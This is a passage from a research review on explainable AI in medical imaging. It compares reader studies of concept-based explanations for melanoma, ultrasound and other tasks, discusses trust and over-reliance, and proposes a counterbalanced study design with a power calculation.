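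None of these measures shows that an explanation is faithful. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), a framework for medical imaging, therefore treats plausibility, fidelity to the model and usefulness as separate things to test. Its example is a flawed classifier that uses patient information in the image background to tell sick patients from healthy ones. A map that highlights this information is faithful to the model but implausible, because it misses the tumour.

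### Trust and reliance

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is how far the model changes what a person does. For example, a sonographer estimates from an ultrasound image that a pregnancy is 200 days along, sees that the model's estimate is 220, and changes the estimate to 215. The sonographer has moved 15 of the 20 days, or 75% of the way, to the model's estimate. If the true figure is 218, the model was closer, so relying on it was appropriate. If the true figure is 204, the sonographer was closer, and the change is over-reliance. Staying at 200 when the true figure is 218 would be under-reliance.

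More trust is an improvement only when the model is right. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, describe the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice creates unwarranted trust in the model. In some of the studies covered by *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the advice was incorrect, which is a good result.

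Few researchers test explanations with people. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust or confidence, 24 found an increase. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations protect people from the model's errors. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

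### The dermatology reader study

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that both name and locate concepts. Their model looks for features that dermatologists use, such as "grey patterns". As in a concept bottleneck model, these features determine the diagnosis. The model diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features, and otherwise a nevus, or mole. For training, fourteen dermatologists labelled the features and marked where they appeared, and the training loss was lower when the model's Grad-CAM maps overlapped more with their markings.

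Users saw the name of each feature and a polygon around the region that most influenced its detection. The researchers chose polygons because the dermatologists they consulted said coloured heatmaps hid the lesion.

The study had three phases, at least two weeks apart. Clinicians diagnosed 15 images without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. They didn't know the images were the same each time. Of the 116 clinicians who finished, seven had joined at the second phase.

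Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on nevi, was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% with both the diagnosis and explanations. The diagnosis added 6.1 percentage points and the explanations another 0.9, but the second gain could be due to chance (p = 0.34). All participants went through the phases in the same order, so practice could have contributed to both gains.

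Explanations also made clinicians agree with the AI slightly more often, in 79.5% of cases instead of 77.1%. On images that the AI got wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, though this rise was not statistically significant. The AI was right about 81% of the time, so by these figures clinicians accepted about 1.5 more correct diagnoses and 0.9 more wrong ones per 100 images. More than a third of the extra agreement was with errors, which helps to explain why accuracy hardly changed.

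Clinicians rated their confidence and trust from 1 to 10. Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%. But average confidence rose only from about 7.5 to 7.8, and average trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, or roughly 3.5% each. The larger percentages are probably averages of the relative change for each image. Such averages exaggerate gains, because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100% but a fall from 4 to 2 as only −50%.

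Clinicians' trust did not depend on how certain the AI was. In the last phase, they could see whether the AI had found strong evidence for a feature, but their average trust was 6.95 when it had and 6.96 when it hadn't. Trust depended far more on whether they agreed with the AI's diagnosis, averaging 7.55 over the two phases with AI when they did and 4.80 when they didn't. When the clinician and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians also tended to trust the AI more if its features matched the ones they had chosen in the first phase (a correlation of 0.23). An explanation can apparently gain trust by resembling the reader's own reasons, whether or not the model is right.

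### The eye-tracking follow-up

The same group found a clearer benefit the next year. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images with the AI's diagnosis alone and, at least two weeks later, the same images with explanations added. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), a gain of less than half an image per person. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

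The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference from 2024. The model was more accurate, participants didn't have to rate their confidence and trust, and the explanation showed only the feature the AI was most confident about. If that last reason is correct, shorter explanations may help more. But the phases again came in a fixed order, and no group saw the AI's diagnosis alone twice, so practice could account for some of the gain. The researchers consider this unlikely because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before.

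Eye tracking showed that dermatologists examined images more closely when they disagreed with the AI. Without explanations, they fixed their gaze on an average of 19.6 points when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. On images that the AI got wrong, the researchers found no significant difference with or without explanations, so there is no sign that explanations led people to examine the AI's errors more closely.

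### Other clinical studies

Most of the benefit in other reader studies also comes from the model's answer. The table includes a study of 35 neurosurgeons that Ud Din and colleagues describe and the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues. The explanations were heatmaps in the first study, and heatmaps with parts of similar training images in the second.

| Task | Measure | No AI | AI alone | AI with explanation |
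|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 2024 | Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanoma, 2025 | Balanced accuracy | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Brain tumours | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Length of pregnancy | Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

Only the 2025 melanoma study found a statistically significant gain from explanations. The neurosurgeons changed some decisions because of the heatmaps, but 31% of these changes were wrong.

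The ten clinicians in the ultrasound study reacted very differently to explanations. Some made larger errors with explanations than without, and nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand predicted who would benefit. Confidence rose slightly, but trust did not. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better to copy it. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, so a tool that only made people more sceptical would have made them less accurate.

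There is less evidence on named concepts. Ud Din and colleagues found six studies of concept-based explanations, but their review leaves out the two on melanoma. In the largest of the six, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of fetal ultrasound scans useful in about three quarters of cases. In a study of prostate MRI, seven radiologists improved with interactive concept explanations. In another prostate MRI study, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly, mainly because the heatmaps marked the wrong places. These groups are small and the studies differ in design. In another small study, however, concept scores and example images made six clinicians more confident in incorrect predictions as well as correct ones.

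The review also mentions an experiment with 92 radiologists in which people, rather than a model, designed the explanations. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions. Since the researchers could make these explanations as clear as they liked, better concept detectors may not be enough to reduce this reliance.

### FaCT

Other studies test whether people can understand the concepts at all. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents an image classifier whose class scores are exact sums of concept contributions. The model learns its concepts without labels, so they have no names. Each concept has a position map that splits its activation exactly among the pixels.

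In the user study, 38 volunteers looked at the ten images that most activated a concept and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable it was. They rated 200 of FaCT's concepts and, for comparison, 60 individual channels from a network of the same type, and found FaCT's concepts far more interpretable than the channels. To test the maps, some groups saw each concept with maps and others saw it without them. The maps raised scores by about 0.5 points for concepts from early layers, which tend to be simple patterns, and by less for those from late layers. A concept for upward-facing curves gained 2.5 points, presumably because it is hard to tell from ten whole photographs that the curve is what they share.

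The size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers plot the effect of the maps only for concepts that scored 2.5 or less without the maps. Some of these concepts scored low by chance, so a new group of raters would probably score them higher even if the maps did nothing. Participants also didn't have to show that they understood a concept, and someone who confidently misread it would have given it a high rating. Asking participants to pick out new images containing the concept would have tested their understanding.

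### SketchXplain

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) turns located concepts into a line drawing. For photographs of faces, a bottleneck model detects facial movements such as a raised brow and predicts the expression from them. Heatmaps for the important movements determine where the drawing starts, and an optimiser then adjusts the strokes until CLIP rates the drawing as similar to the photograph and to the predicted label.

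In the main study, 176 people saw pictures for between 33 and 167 milliseconds, then chose one of six expressions and up to three facial movements. The pictures were SketchXplain drawings, simple outlines, sketches by an earlier method called CLIPasso, heatmaps, photographs masked by a heatmap, or the original photographs. At 33 milliseconds, people matched the AI's label more often with SketchXplain or an outline than with the original photograph. At longer durations, they matched it most often with the original photograph. They also matched the label more often with SketchXplain than with CLIPasso. At all but the shortest duration, people recalled more of the relevant facial movements with SketchXplain than with any other picture except the original photograph.

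Heatmaps alone did worst, but participants saw them without the face underneath, which is not how people normally use them. The masked photograph is a fairer comparison, and participants still recalled facial movements better with SketchXplain.

A match with the AI's label shows that the drawing communicates the label, not that it explains the decision. The optimiser pulls the drawing towards the predicted label, so if the model mistakes a sad face for an angry one, the drawing may look angrier than the photograph. Zhang and colleagues say they did not test whether people can use the drawings to find the AI's errors. They also did not compare the drawings with a plain list of concept names.

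A smaller study had ten people without medical training think aloud while judging skin lesions, with line drawings laid over the photographs. They found the drawings more helpful than heatmaps, which blurred the lesion's border, but the more detailed drawings took longer to understand. The study did not measure whether their diagnoses improved.

### A study design

A practitioner can separate the effect of named concepts from the effect of the AI's answer by comparing four conditions: no AI, the AI's answer alone, the answer with a plain heatmap, and the answer with named concepts and their positions. With a different set of images for each condition, each participant can complete all four without seeing any image twice.

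| Group | Image set 1 | Image set 2 | Image set 3 | Image set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No AI | AI alone | Heatmap | Named concepts |
| B | AI alone | Heatmap | Named concepts | No AI |
| C | Heatmap | Named concepts | No AI | AI alone |
| D | Named concepts | No AI | AI alone | Heatmap |

Every image appears in every condition, and varying the order of the sets within each group evens out the effects of practice and fatigue. A set should contain at most about 20 images, because participants in the pilot for the 2025 melanoma study tired beyond that number.

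The gain from explanations in that study was 0.29 standard deviations of the individual changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size, a study needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.29² ≈ 93 people if each person takes part in both conditions. Using different images in each condition adds noise, so the real number is somewhat higher. Detecting the same gain with separate groups would take about 310 people per condition, based on the spread of scores in the 2025 study. Of the 51 studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 33 had ten clinicians or fewer.

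Each set of images needs enough real errors by the model, for example 6 in 20. Flipping correct answers at random would be a poor substitute, because the explanation would still support the original answer. Researchers should report results for right and wrong answers separately, then weight them by how often the model is right in practice. Suppose concepts raise people's accuracy by 2 percentage points where the model is right and lower it by 8 where it is wrong. The net effect is a gain of 1 point if the model is right 90% of the time, but a loss of half a point if it is right 75% of the time.

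*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) recommends adding a further condition in which participants also see the model's uncertainty, and recording how often clinicians override the AI. Participants could also use the explanation to predict the model's answer before seeing it. This is most informative when the model is wrong, because participants can't predict its answer just by knowing the right one.

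Deliberately wrong concept maps belong in a separate block at the end of the study, since participants who notice them may stop trusting the genuine ones. For half of the images, the researcher moves an outline, swaps two concept names, or adds a concept that the image doesn't contain, while leaving the model's answer unchanged. The other half keep their original maps, which the researcher has checked against human masks. Participants mark any explanation that looks wrong. If they flag 60% of the altered maps but also 50% of the correct ones, they can barely tell the difference. Their confidence in the model's answer is also worth recording, because if it rises as much with altered maps as with correct ones, the explanations persuade people regardless of what they show.
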